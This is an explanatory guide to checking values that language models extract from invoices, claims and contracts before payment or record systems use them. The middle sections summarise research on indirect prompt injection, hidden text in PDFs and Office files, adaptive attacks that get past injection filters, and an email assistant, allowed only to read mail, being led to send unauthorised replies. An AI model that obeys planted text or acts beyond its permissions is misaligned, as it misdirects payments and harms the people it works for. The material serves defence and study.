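# Validating Values Extracted by Language Models Before Other Systems Use Them

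## What is being checked, and how often it is wrong

Companies, insurers and hospitals use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to extract data from documents. The model reads an invoice, medical report, insurance claim or contract and returns a few named values, such as an amount, a date, a supplier's name, a diagnosis code or a bank account number. Other software then pays the amount, stores the code in a patient's record or writes the date into a database, often without anyone opening the document again. Validation treats each value as unproven and tests it before other software uses it.

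An *extracted value* is a single field that the model returns after reading a document. A *downstream system* is software that uses that value, such as a payment system, a patient record system or a database.

### From file to payment

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF. A text extractor copies the text from the PDF or, if the PDF is a scan, uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the pictures of letters into text. The model receives this text, though some providers' models also accept the PDF itself. It also receives an instruction and a schema, which lists the fields to fill and the data type of each, such as a number for the total and text for the supplier's name. The model returns structured output, usually in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values.

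Ordinary code then checks the values against the document, each other, limits, and lists of known suppliers and accounts. A person looks at any that fail. Values that pass go to the downstream system, which in this case pays the supplier.

Take an invented invoice with a subtotal of €4,000.00, 20% tax of €800.00 and a total of €4,800.00. The buyer has 24 earlier invoices from the same supplier. Their median is €4,500 and their median absolute deviation, the median distance of the individual invoices from that middle value, is €600, so a bill for €4,800 is nothing unusual. Four things can go wrong with it:

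| Case | What the invoice shows | What the model returns | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost decimal point | Total €4,800.00 | Total €480,000 | Honest error: the amount is a hundred times too large |
| Subtotal taken for total | Subtotal €4,000.00, total €4,800.00 | Total €4,000.00 | Honest error: a real number from the wrong line |
| Replaced account | The right amounts, with an attacker's bank account | Exactly what the invoice shows | Fraud: the payment goes to the attacker |
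| Raised price | €4,916.67 plus €983.33 tax, total €5,900.00, the supplier's usual account | Exactly what the invoice shows | Fraud: the goods cost €4,800.00 |

In both frauds, the model extracts the value correctly, but the document already contains false information. Comparing the extracted value with the document can expose honest errors, but for these frauds it only confirms that the model correctly copied the attacker's account or the inflated price. Outsiders can also plant text that changes what the model returns, though neither fraud requires this.

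### Why valid form guarantees so little

All four cases are *schema-valid*, meaning they have the required fields with the required data types. Model providers have put a lot of engineering into achieving this.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the software can pick. According to *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do this in their structured output modes by compiling the schema into a grammar, such as a finite-state automaton (a map of which symbols may follow which), and letting the model emit only tokens that the grammar allows.

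When the model reaches the total on the worked invoice, the schema requires a number, so the model can write digits but not letters. 4800.00, 4000.00 and 480000 are all valid numbers, and the grammar cannot favour the true total over the other two because it comes from the schema alone and contains nothing about this invoice. The constraint may also do harm. If the schema requires a purchase order number and the invoice has none, the model cannot leave the field out, and it has to write something unless the schema also permits an empty value.

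Enforcing a schema has a small measured effect on whether values are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested three models on meeting transcripts with and without schema enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of schema-valid answers by nearly ten percentage points for two Gemini models, but the share fell by six points for GPT-5.4. The share of exactly correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

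Structured output mode guarantees the form of the output only under some conditions. When Ferguson and colleagues used it to repeat 210 extractions from long or complicated PDFs, valid output fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected their schema for résumés. They tested models of the GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 generation, and newer models do far better on easier material. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, got schema-valid output from GPT-5.6 in 98.8% of calls on web pages. Providers can apparently prevent most errors of form when schemas are of moderate size.

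The non-profit foundation OWASP publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities. One entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. The entry distinguishes this from overreliance, the broader concern that people depend too much on the accuracy and appropriateness of what models produce. Most of the entry's examples involve code injection, where output runs as a command in a system shell, as JavaScript in a browser or as a query that deletes a database's tables.

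The worked invoice needs a different defence. A parameterised query, one of the remedies OWASP recommends, protects the database by keeping data separate from commands, but it would still store €480,000 in the payments table. As with improper output handling, the check on an extracted value has to happen before the value is passed on. As with overreliance, the check has to catch a value that is well formed but false. OWASP's advice to treat the model like any other user, whose input the backend validates before using it, applies here unchanged.

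### Measured error rates

Published error rates for extracted values range from about 2% on a narrow clinical task to more than 75% on long meeting transcripts. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to extract and how they scored the results.

Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on 5,000 text records built from Wikipedia passages, 209 records from OCR transcripts of PDFs and 115 from meeting transcripts. They gave the models only text, so the results don't measure how well the models process images or audio. A value counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. On the Wikipedia records, the best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of values right, and models whose output fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17–25% of values wrong. (The paper's own summary gives that range as 17–31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, whose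 output fitted the schema only 85.8% of the time.) The best scores were 67.2% on the PDF transcripts and 23.7% on the meeting transcripts, which are much longer.

These figures probably overstate how often a model would get an invoice total wrong. Exact matching marks "USA" as wrong when the expected answer is "United States", and it also rejects an ISBN without its prefix and a correct list in a different order. One sample schema requires a free-text field for the model's reasoning, which no model is likely to reproduce word for word. The Wikipedia questions require the model to combine several passages, and the team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. GPT-5.4 scores 88.7% when overlapping words earn credit, compared with 82.5% under exact matching.

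But some extracted values are wrong under any scoring rule. In one meeting, the participants named a target market of people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned 25 to 35. Malformed output doesn't explain GPT-5.4's result either, because its output fitted the schema 99.97% of the time.

Human checking avoids the problem with exact matches. Brach and colleagues, most of whom work for the web-scraping company ScrapeGraphAI, took 100 extractions that GPT-5-nano had made from web pages, after discarding any that were not schema-valid. Three of them then compared every value with its page. They changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), added 23 and removed 44, and left 23 of the 100 extractions untouched. GPT-5-nano is a small, cheap model, and the team reports no measure of agreement between the checkers, so the exact share should be treated with some caution.

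GPT-5.6, the most recent model in any of these tests, was run on the same 100 pages. Its output was schema-valid every time and it filled almost exactly the right set of fields, yet its values scored 0.595 against the human-corrected ones, below GPT-5-nano's 0.640. The score measures similarity of wording, so it does not mean that 40% of the values were wrong. The comparison also favors GPT-5-nano, because the corrected answers began as its drafts. The result does suggest that a newer model can get the format right and still differ from the human-checked values in content.

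Ferguson and colleagues report the most alarming numbers, which also need the most careful interpretation. They gave six models 35 PDFs of five kinds, for which human annotators had recorded 12,867 correct values. On sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. However, a "field" can be an entire nested list of athletes, which may fail because of a structural discrepancy even when most of the individual values are correct. On company filings with the US securities regulator, which called for a schema of 369 fields, no model produced a valid output. This kind of failure is expensive but easy to notice, and the result may not hold for current models. The loan agreements are closer to an accounts department's work, with 13 fields spread over an average of 137 pages. The four models that could open files of that length got between 81% and 87% of fields right.

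At the other end is a narrow clinical task. *Dementia-R1* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract past test scores from doctors' notes as training data for forecasting dementia. It extracted three scores: the Mini-Mental State Examination (0 to 30), the Global Deterioration Scale (1 to 7) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (0 to 3). A human expert audited 600 notes and found 98.17% of the values correct. Each score has its own name and a short range, which leaves little room for confusion. An invoice total probably falls somewhere between this task and the Wikipedia questions, because it is a single printed number but appears among several others that look just like it.

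The answer keys used to measure accuracy can also be wrong. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, found substantial numbers of wrong or inconsistent answers in every public benchmark they reviewed. One key, for example, records an examination date as a date of birth. Goh and Mueller therefore cleaned up two existing datasets and created two new ones. They work for Cleanlab, which makes the error-detection method they were testing, but the accuracy of the underlying models does not depend on that method.

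### From wrong fields to wrong documents

Every field that matters to a payment must be right, and small error rates add up quickly across a document. If each of ten fields is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right about 82% of the time (0.98^10), so nearly one invoice in five contains at least one wrong value.

We can use Goh and Mueller's results to test whether errors are independent. The table gives their figures for GPT-5 on three extraction tasks (their fourth involves calculating statistics from tables). The last column is the field accuracy raised to the power of the number of fields.

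| Task | Fields per document | Fields right | Documents fully right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial entities in news and filings | 7 | 94.9% | 70.0% | 69% |
| Personal data in messages | 56 | 97.9% | 46.0% | 30% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30.0% | 35% |

The independence assumption fits the financial entities almost perfectly. Each insurance field contains several subfields, which helps explain the low field accuracy. The insurance percentages look like they come from about 30 claims, so the difference between 30% and 35% could easily be chance.

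For personal data, 46% of documents come out fully right, well above the 30% or so that independent errors would produce, so the errors must cluster in certain documents. Differences in difficulty between fields cannot account for this, because with independent errors they would lower the expected figure further. The average document has about 1.2 wrong fields (56 times 2.1%), and since only 54% of documents have any, a flawed document has about 2.2. The 97.9% accuracy per field is also less impressive than it looks, since a program that returned nothing would score 93% on the sample document that Goh and Mueller print, where 52 of the 56 fields are correctly empty.

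Clustering changes how many invoices contain errors, but not the total number of errors. If each invoice has ten fields and 98% of values are extracted correctly, 1,000 invoices will contain 200 wrong values. If the errors are independent, about 183 invoices contain at least one. If each affected invoice has four errors, only 50 invoices are affected. The share of invoices that are fully correct can range from 80%, if no invoice has more than one error, to 98%, if every affected invoice is wrong in all ten fields.

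Clustering mostly makes human review easier, because the errors are in fewer documents and finding one is a reason to check the rest of the page. But it can also cause arithmetic checks to miss errors. When a PDF holds two invoices and the model reads the subtotal, tax and total from the wrong one, all three numbers are wrong but still add up.

### Kinds of honest error

Choosing which checks to build takes more than an error rate. It helps to sort unintentional errors by what happened to the value, because each kind leaves different evidence.

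In a wrong-role error, the model puts a value from the document in the wrong field. The standard example is a subtotal extracted as the total. Goh and Mueller list confusion between similar items, such as dates, among the recurring errors in their tests. They also report that GPT-4.1-mini read a message about a "sex education seminar" and entered "sex" as a person's sex. A plain text search would find these values in the document and seem to confirm them.

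A similar error is extracting the wrong date or entity, where the value belongs to another event, person or company. A sample insurance claim in the same benchmark gives the submission date and the policy's start date, but describes the accident only as having happened "yesterday". The field asks for the incident date, and a model could plausibly return either of the two written dates instead.

A unit or decimal error keeps the digits but changes the size of the value. Losing the decimal point, for example, turns €4,800.00 into €480,000. Differences in national number formats can cause the same kind of error. A German invoice may print the amount as 4.800,00, which software will read as €4.80 if it treats the point as a decimal mark. These errors tend to be large, so they are dangerous but also comparatively easy to notice.

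Invented values have no source in the document. GPT-4.1-mini, reading a shopkeeper's account of a customer who slipped on a wet floor, returned an insured object with the identifier OBJ-000001, although the shopkeeper had mentioned no such object. Singh and colleagues record a subtler case, in which "country music artist" became "American country music artist". The added nationality is plausible and might be true, but the passage did not give one.

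The last kind of error is omission, where the document contains the value but the model leaves the field empty or drops part of the value. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, the sentence begins with the company name "Crestview", but the model returned no company. Ferguson and colleagues score omission separately from invention because invention puts false information into the downstream system, while omission loses true information. An empty field passes schema validation if the schema allows it, and it may be correct, since many documents have no purchase order number or discount. A check that searches the document for the returned value has nothing to search for when the field is empty, so somebody has to decide in advance which fields may never be empty.

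## How someone outside can change an extracted value

Invoices, claims and contracts come from outside the organisation that processes them, so the sender decides what the model reads. A criminal who breaks into a supplier's mailbox and edits an invoice before it goes out has the same power. An attacker can use it in four ways:

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the model does | Would a careful reader of the page notice? |
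|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Text in the file, often formatted so that people cannot see it | Follows the planted text instead of its task | Not if the text is invisible |
| Planted facts | One false statement among true ones | Does its task correctly and returns a false value | They would see the statement, but it looks like ordinary business information |
| Extraction divergence | Formatting that people and software interpret differently | Correctly reports what the text extractor passed to it | No, because the page looks normal |
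| Openly false document | The whole document | Copies it correctly | Only if they know something that the document doesn't tell them |

The first route is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in a document so that a model reading it follows the text instead of its task. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, because an unsuspecting employee submits the file. In the example invoice, invisible text could lead the model to return a total of €9,800.00 while the page still shows €4,800.00. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) cites press reports that job applicants already hide text in résumés for AI screening software to read.

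Someone outside can change an extracted value by planting a fact in the source text, without including any instruction. Suppose an email thread accompanies the invoice, and one message gives a new bank account and says it replaces the old one. A model asked to find the account to pay could reasonably choose the new one, and a careful clerk might well do the same.

*Extraction divergence* is a difference between what a person sees in a file and what the text extractor passes to the model. The example invoice could show the supplier's real account number on the page and contain the attacker's in a place that only the extractor reads.

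The replaced account and the raised price are both false values printed in plain view on the invoice. A clerk who remembers the supplier's account or the agreed price might object, but someone who has only the invoice has no reason to.

A person who compares the value the model returned with the page on the screen can catch the effects of hidden instructions and extraction divergence, even without finding out how the value was changed.

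### Taking over the task or changing one value

Most research on prompt injection concerns agents, systems where the model also chooses and runs tools, for example to send an email or make a payment. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and built a benchmark called AgentPI, which separates two outcomes that other benchmarks tend to mix.

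In *action switching*, the planted text makes the agent use the wrong tool. For example, the user asks for an account balance and the agent transfers money. In *parameter manipulation*, the agent uses the right tool but fills in a wrong value from the document, such as an account number or a filename.

A model that only fills in a schema has no tools to misuse, so action switching hardly applies to it, but it is fully exposed to parameter manipulation. If a payment system uses the extracted values, for example, an attacker only needs to change the recipient or amount of a payment that would be made anyway.

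Wang and colleagues' results suggest that defences built to stop action switching do little against parameter manipulation. They ran eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two of the stricter ones, Progent and Melon, check the actions an agent tries to take, and they cut action switching to almost nothing. Against parameter manipulation, neither did much better than no defence. The payment tool is allowed, so a payment to the wrong account passes. A newer model might be fooled by fewer of these attacks, but a defence that only checks whether a tool is allowed would still miss the ones that fool it.

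Some defences stop the agent from acting on anything it reads. Wang and colleagues report that 34 of 41 published defences cannot support tasks where a document determines the agent's next step. Extraction is always such a task, because the document has to influence the answer. An account number, for example, has to come from the invoice.

### A spreadsheet with two totals

Li provides the most detailed evidence on extraction divergence, for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. These files are ZIP archives that store content separately from the rules for displaying it. A person sees the content with those rules applied, but many extractors skip them, so the extracted text can differ from what the person sees.

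A budget spreadsheet's total cell might store 1,000,000 but have a number format that makes Excel divide the value by a thousand for display, an ordinary feature for showing figures in thousands. A manager sees $1,000 and approves it, but the model receives 1,000,000.

To find out how common such gaps are, Li put unique marker strings in the places where these files can hold text, which Li calls channels, and ran ten widely used extractors on them. A marker in the output meant that text in that channel would reach the model. In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them the extractor picked up something invisible, such as a hidden row, a hidden sheet or text beyond the edge of a slide. In the other 12 it dropped something visible, such as a footer, a footnote or a text box. Every extractor failed on at least one channel. In a separate test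 of the number format, six of the seven extractors that read spreadsheets returned the stored 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika returned $1,000.

Li then built five attacks and tried each one ten times on eight products. Four were chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four were coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Antigravity and GitHub Copilot CLI). An attack succeeded if the product adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

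| Attack | What a person sees | What the extractor can pass on | Success in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Hidden text | No security certification | A claim to hold one | 65% |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |
| Text outside the main body | A pressure limit in the footer | No limit | 58% |
| Rearranged text boxes | The contractor indemnifies the client | The client indemnifies the contractor | 50% |

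The number format misled all four chat assistants in every trial. It also misled Claude Code and Copilot CLI in all ten trials, Codex in nine, and Antigravity in one. No product withstood all five attacks.

The software between the file and the model seems to affect an attack's success more than the model does. The attacks worked in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant but 24% on Claude Code, and in 100% on Gemini but 22% on Google's Antigravity. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and inspected its parts, and Antigravity could then report that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

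Li checked this by giving three recent models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, only the extracted text and asking for the total due on the invoice. All three answered 1,000,000 in all ten trials, and none of them questioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 even added up the line items and found that they matched the total. They matched because the extractor had ignored the number format on those cells too.

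The percentages may not reflect rates for a payment system, because Li used only a few documents per attack, asked the chat assistants only to summarise them, and had another language model judge the answers. A thousandfold change is also fairly easy to catch, since it would turn the example invoice into a bill for €4.8 million. A second account number in a hidden row would be harder to spot, because the amount would stay the same.

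Unusual formatting is a poor warning sign of an attack. Li examined 2,229 real files, mostly from government sources, and found number formats that materially changed a displayed value in 7% of the spreadsheets. Hidden sheets and hidden rows each appeared in about 5–6%. Refusing such files would turn away many honest senders. Extraction divergence can therefore also cause an error without an attacker, such as when a supplier prefers to show amounts in thousands.

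### Rebuilding what a person sees

Li's proposed defence, Prism, reconstructs the visible document and gives it to the model. It first collects every piece of text and every cell in the file. Next it removes whatever the normal view hides, such as hidden rows or white text on a white page. It then applies the number formats, so that 1,000,000 becomes 1,000, and joins the remaining pieces in order. The published file standard specifies these steps, so Prism can do them without drawing the page. The steps take about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, Microsoft's popular extractor.

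The standard doesn't specify everything, so the position of a floating text box can depend on the program that displays the file. For such cases, Prism draws the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and has a vision model read both pictures. Prism uses the readings if they agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they differ. This takes about 12 seconds. Almost every presentation needs it, but only about 4% of spreadsheets do.

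Prism recovered the visible content in all five attacks. Li also generated 28 more documents and gave each to the same three models. All 84 answers were wrong with ordinary extraction, and none were wrong with Prism. A company that cannot replace its extractor can use Prism to check the extractor's output. Used this way, Prism raised an alarm on 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%).

These results are strong, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and the 28 extra documents vary four mechanisms that Prism already handles. Prism does not yet cover chart text or print headers in spreadsheets. Text in a half-point font gets past the fast part, and Li has not yet tested whether the slow part would catch it. Prism does not read PDFs, scans or older Office formats, which excludes a large share of invoices. Li cites a study by Side Liu and Jiang Ming that found the same kind of gap in PDFs.

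Even a perfect version would only ensure that the model and the person read the same document, so it would not stop the replaced account.

### Hidden text in PDFs

A PDF can contain text that is white, microscopic, outside the page or set not to appear. The extractor usually copies the words but not their colour, size or position, so a filter that checks its output cannot detect that a sentence was invisible.

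Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, measured how much this loss matters. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, including invoices and receipts, and put hidden instructions in a third of them. They tested several detectors on 2,919 files held out of training. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the files with hidden instructions. A detector that combined the text with features of the file's structure caught 971 of the 973. It also wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files (4%).

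A 4% false alarm rate may be too high for an accounts department. If one invoice in a thousand contained hidden instructions, the detector would flag about 40 harmless invoices for every malicious one.

The high detection rate also depends on knowing the attacker's methods. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left messages hidden in acrostics out of the training data, the detector scored a file containing one above the matching harmless file only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another detector, based only on word frequencies, got a perfect score, but it had partly learned to recognise traces of the software that made the test files, so results on real invoices could be quite different. The test also measured only whether detectors found the hidden text, some of which might not have affected a model.

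### Filters against attackers who adapt

Other filters look for text that resembles an instruction, wherever it comes from, and remove it or block the document. Researchers usually test these filters with a fixed set of attack texts, but a real attacker whose first attempt fails can write another.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this second attempt. Their program gives a language model a ranking of earlier attack texts and the number of times each one worked. The model guesses what kind of defence it faces and writes a new text, and the program tries it out. It stops after six rounds. The attacking model never sees the defence or the inside of the target. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, success rates rose for all four of these defences:

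| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (restricts the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against the adaptive one more than a quarter of the time. With PIGuard or ProtectAI in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell by a quarter to a half, because both tools removed harmless text that the agents needed.

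The choice of model can also make a filter look more effective than it is. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a low success rate with a filter in place is almost no evidence that the filter works.

Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the document determines. In the middle group, which includes paying a bill from a file, the user names the action and the file supplies the amount and the payee. Filters did worst when the document also determined the action. On those tasks, the adaptive attack got past each of the three filters in the table 46–54% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker can write the text for such tasks as ordinary data, so a filter that searches for instructions has nothing to detect. CaMeL and ROPE, two designs that track where each value came from, resisted attacks much better, although CaMeL prevented the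 agents from completing many legitimate tasks.

Planted facts are even harder for filters to catch. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed an authorisation that the user had not given, and the other made a neutral request. They tested whether two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard could tell the emails apart. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random email with the false claim as more suspicious than a random neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59. A false claim of approval can read exactly like a true one, so this is not really a flaw in the classifiers.

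### Newer models and text turned into pictures

Some newer models ignore most known attack texts without any added defence. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and tried a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Developers train models to follow instructions mostly through text and use pictures mainly as things to describe, so the team expected models to read a command in a picture without obeying it. In a preliminary test, they gave six models two conflicting harmless instructions, one as text and one as a picture. The models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text.

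The team then let attackers adapt, pooling attacks from two automated methods and seven human specialists, who spent 144 hours on the task. A case counted as broken if any attack in the pool worked, so the adaptive figures are close to the worst case. These figures come from banking tasks only, whereas the fixed attacks covered a wider set.

| Model | Fixed attacks, as text | Adaptive attacks, as text | Adaptive attacks, as a picture |
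|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest example of why a fixed test shouldn't be trusted. It resisted nearly every attack until the attackers adapted, and then it failed in almost every case. The two strongest models did far better but still failed in about one case in six. Pictures helped some of the cheaper models a great deal but helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite very little.

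The method has limits when used for extraction. A model that reads a picture may get a character wrong. The team found that two of three models solved 9–10 percentage points fewer programming tasks, where a single wrong character can ruin an edit. Such an error can also ruin a bank account number. Scanned invoices get no protection, because they are already pictures. The method also draws the text the extractor produced rather than the original page, so hidden text would appear in the picture too.

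The protection could also fade as training changes. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in pictures, attacks in pictures succeeded 13–19 percentage points more often.

Better resistance to instructions does not help when the input contains none. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 both accepted Li's total of 1,000,000 every time, even though they are newer than any model in the table from the same companies.

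### Whether agents can ever resist

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this is a permanent problem for agents that work without supervision. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that the appropriateness of sharing information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. They extend this theory of privacy to actions. An attacker gives the agent false information about one of these factors that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

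Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have made it up. If the agent has no way to check, its input is the same in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − *p*. These two failure rates add up to one, so reducing either increases the other. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because nothing in the email shows whether the approval is real.

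In their experiments, an attacking model rewrote emails sent to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had allowed the assistant only to read emails, but it sent an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases with the original emails and 96.7% with the rewritten ones. Most often, the attacking model forged an earlier message from the user. The same rewritten emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

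The strongest objection to the proof is that it applies only when the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say plainly that it does not establish that such cases will always exist. The agent could distinguish them by checking a digital signature, asking the user or consulting the company's own records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian respond that each method covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones.

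That answer is persuasive for a general assistant that deals with every kind of email, but invoice processing is much narrower. The claims that matter are mostly who the supplier is, which account it uses, what the company ordered and at what price, and a company can keep its own record of each. If an invoice lists a new bank account, the company can usually find out whether it is genuine by calling a phone number already on file. The raised price is harder to check if nobody recorded the agreed price. The buyer then faces the dilemma from the proof, and careful reading won't resolve it.

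### Aiming inside the checks

An attacker can find out what limits the validation uses and choose a value that passes. Accidental errors aren't chosen this way. If the model drops a decimal point, for example, the total becomes €480,000 regardless of the limit.

The supplier behind the raised price has copies of its 24 earlier invoices and knows which account the buyer expects and what tax rate applies. Its false total of €5,900.00 agrees with the subtotal and tax, and is only about 2.3 median absolute deviations above the median. If the buyer started to question every bill above €5,500, the supplier could charge €5,400 and still take €600 too much.

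Outsiders can also learn how a buyer's system handles invoices. Many extractors are open source, so an attacker can run a file through the software the buyer probably uses and see what it extracts. An attacker can also send several invoices and see which ones the buyer pays. In Ma and colleagues' tests, six rounds of that sort of feedback were enough to get past a filter that had stopped every fixed attack.

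If a model gets 2% of totals wrong on last year's invoices, it will probably get about 2% wrong on similar invoices this year. But that test is almost useless for predicting fraud, because an attacker who finds one gap can exploit it with every later invoice until somebody closes it.

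## Checking a value against the document and the other fields

Ordinary code can check an extracted value almost instantly, without calling another model. The checks work best in a fixed order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, code must convert amounts from text to numbers before it can add them.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type and format | The value is a number, a real calendar date or a listed currency code | Whether it is the right one |
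| Check digits | The characters of an account number fit together | Whether the account exists and who owns it |
| Source match | The value appears in the document, ideally beside the right label | Whether the document is true |
| Cross-field arithmetic | The amounts agree with each other | Whether they are all wrong together |
| Date order | The dates form a possible sequence | Whether each date is the right one |

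Running all five checks is useful even after one fails, because together the results help to identify the error. A total that appears on the page but fails the sum check probably comes from the wrong line, while one that appears nowhere on the page is more likely to be misread or invented.

### Turning text into numbers

The type and format check catches a little more than schema validation, since it can reject 31 February or a nonexistent currency code. It also has to parse both 4,800.00 and the German 4.800,00 correctly.

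*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule from work at the Singaporean bank OCBC. The code treats the last point or comma as the decimal mark if one or two digits follow it, and removes all other separators. The rule converts both 4,800.00 and 4.800,00 to 4800.00. It also converts 4.800 to 4800, which is right for a German price but wrong for a weight of 4.800 kilograms.

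Mistakes here spread to the later checks. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, ran arithmetic checks on two sets of hand-labelled receipts. Even so, 3.5% of the receipts in one set and 4.5% in the other failed, most often because the code had confused points and commas.

### Check digits in a bank account number

An international bank account number (IBAN) starts with a country code and two check digits, which the bank calculates from the rest of the number. SWIFT's *IBAN Registry* (2024) lists each country's format, such as 22 characters for Germany, so code can first confirm the length and pattern.

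ibanchecker.cash's *IBAN Checksum Verifier* uses the sample number DE89370400440532013000. The test has four steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 370400440532013000DE89.
2. Replace each letter with a number, starting from A = 10. D becomes 13 and E becomes 14, which gives 370400440532013000131489.
3. Divide by 97.
4. Accept the IBAN if the remainder is 1, as it is here.

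If OCR misreads 0532 as 0582, the remainder becomes 76 and the check fails. Any single wrong digit will fail, because it changes the number by between one and nine times a power of ten, and 97 never divides such a change exactly. Swapping two different digits always fails too. A few swaps of a letter and a digit pass, such as "B1" for "1B", because both become 111, but the country's pattern will often catch those.

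Larger errors can pass by chance. There are 97 possible remainders, so about one random string in 97 gives the right one. An account number that a model invented in the correct German format would pass about 1% of the time. A sample number that the model reproduced from its training data would pass every time.

The check does not detect a fraudster's IBAN if the account is real. In the replaced account case, the attacker's bank calculated the check digits correctly, so the remainder is 1 and the IBAN passes. The buyer's own IBAN would also pass if the model copied it from elsewhere on the invoice.

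### Finding the value in the document

A source match searches the document for the extracted value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, which is part of a system called HALO. It looks for an exact match, an approximate match, and a match near an expected label such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:". The paper was written by a team at the software vendor FlowX.AI. It gives no evidence of how well the method works, because the only performance figures in its case study are illustrative numbers for an invented insurer.

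The code first normalises the extracted value and the document's text, converting both to a common form so that "€4,800.00" can match 4800.0. The form depends on the type of value. Jin and colleagues turn amounts into numbers and accept a difference of up to half a cent. They convert identifiers to lower case and remove the punctuation.

The identifier rule is unsafe for amounts. It turns the invoice's "€4,800.00" into 480000, which is also what the model returned when it dropped the decimal point, so the search would accept a total that is a hundred times too large. Comparing the two values as numbers, 4,800 and 480,000, exposes the error.

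Rules for dates can also be too loose. Jin and colleagues ignore the order of day, month and year, and count two dates as a match if they share at least two of these parts. This handles untidy entries such as "DEC31/01", but it also matches 3 April 2020 with 3 September 2020, so a payment deadline needs a stricter rule.

The code searches the document for exact matches of the normalised value and records the location of each one. If there are none, the model may have misread or invented the value.

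**Approximate matches are acceptable for names and addresses.** OCR may drop an accent or split an address across several lines, so a correct name or address may not match the OCR text exactly. Amounts and account numbers should match exactly. Extracting "4,900.00" instead of "4,800.00" gets only one of eight characters wrong, but would overpay the supplier by €100.

The code has to check the words beside a number as well as the number itself. The worked invoice contains €4,000.00, so a plain search finds it even when the model has wrongly returned it as the total. The code should match whole words, because "Subtotal" contains "total", and it needs a separate rule for labels such as "Total excluding tax".

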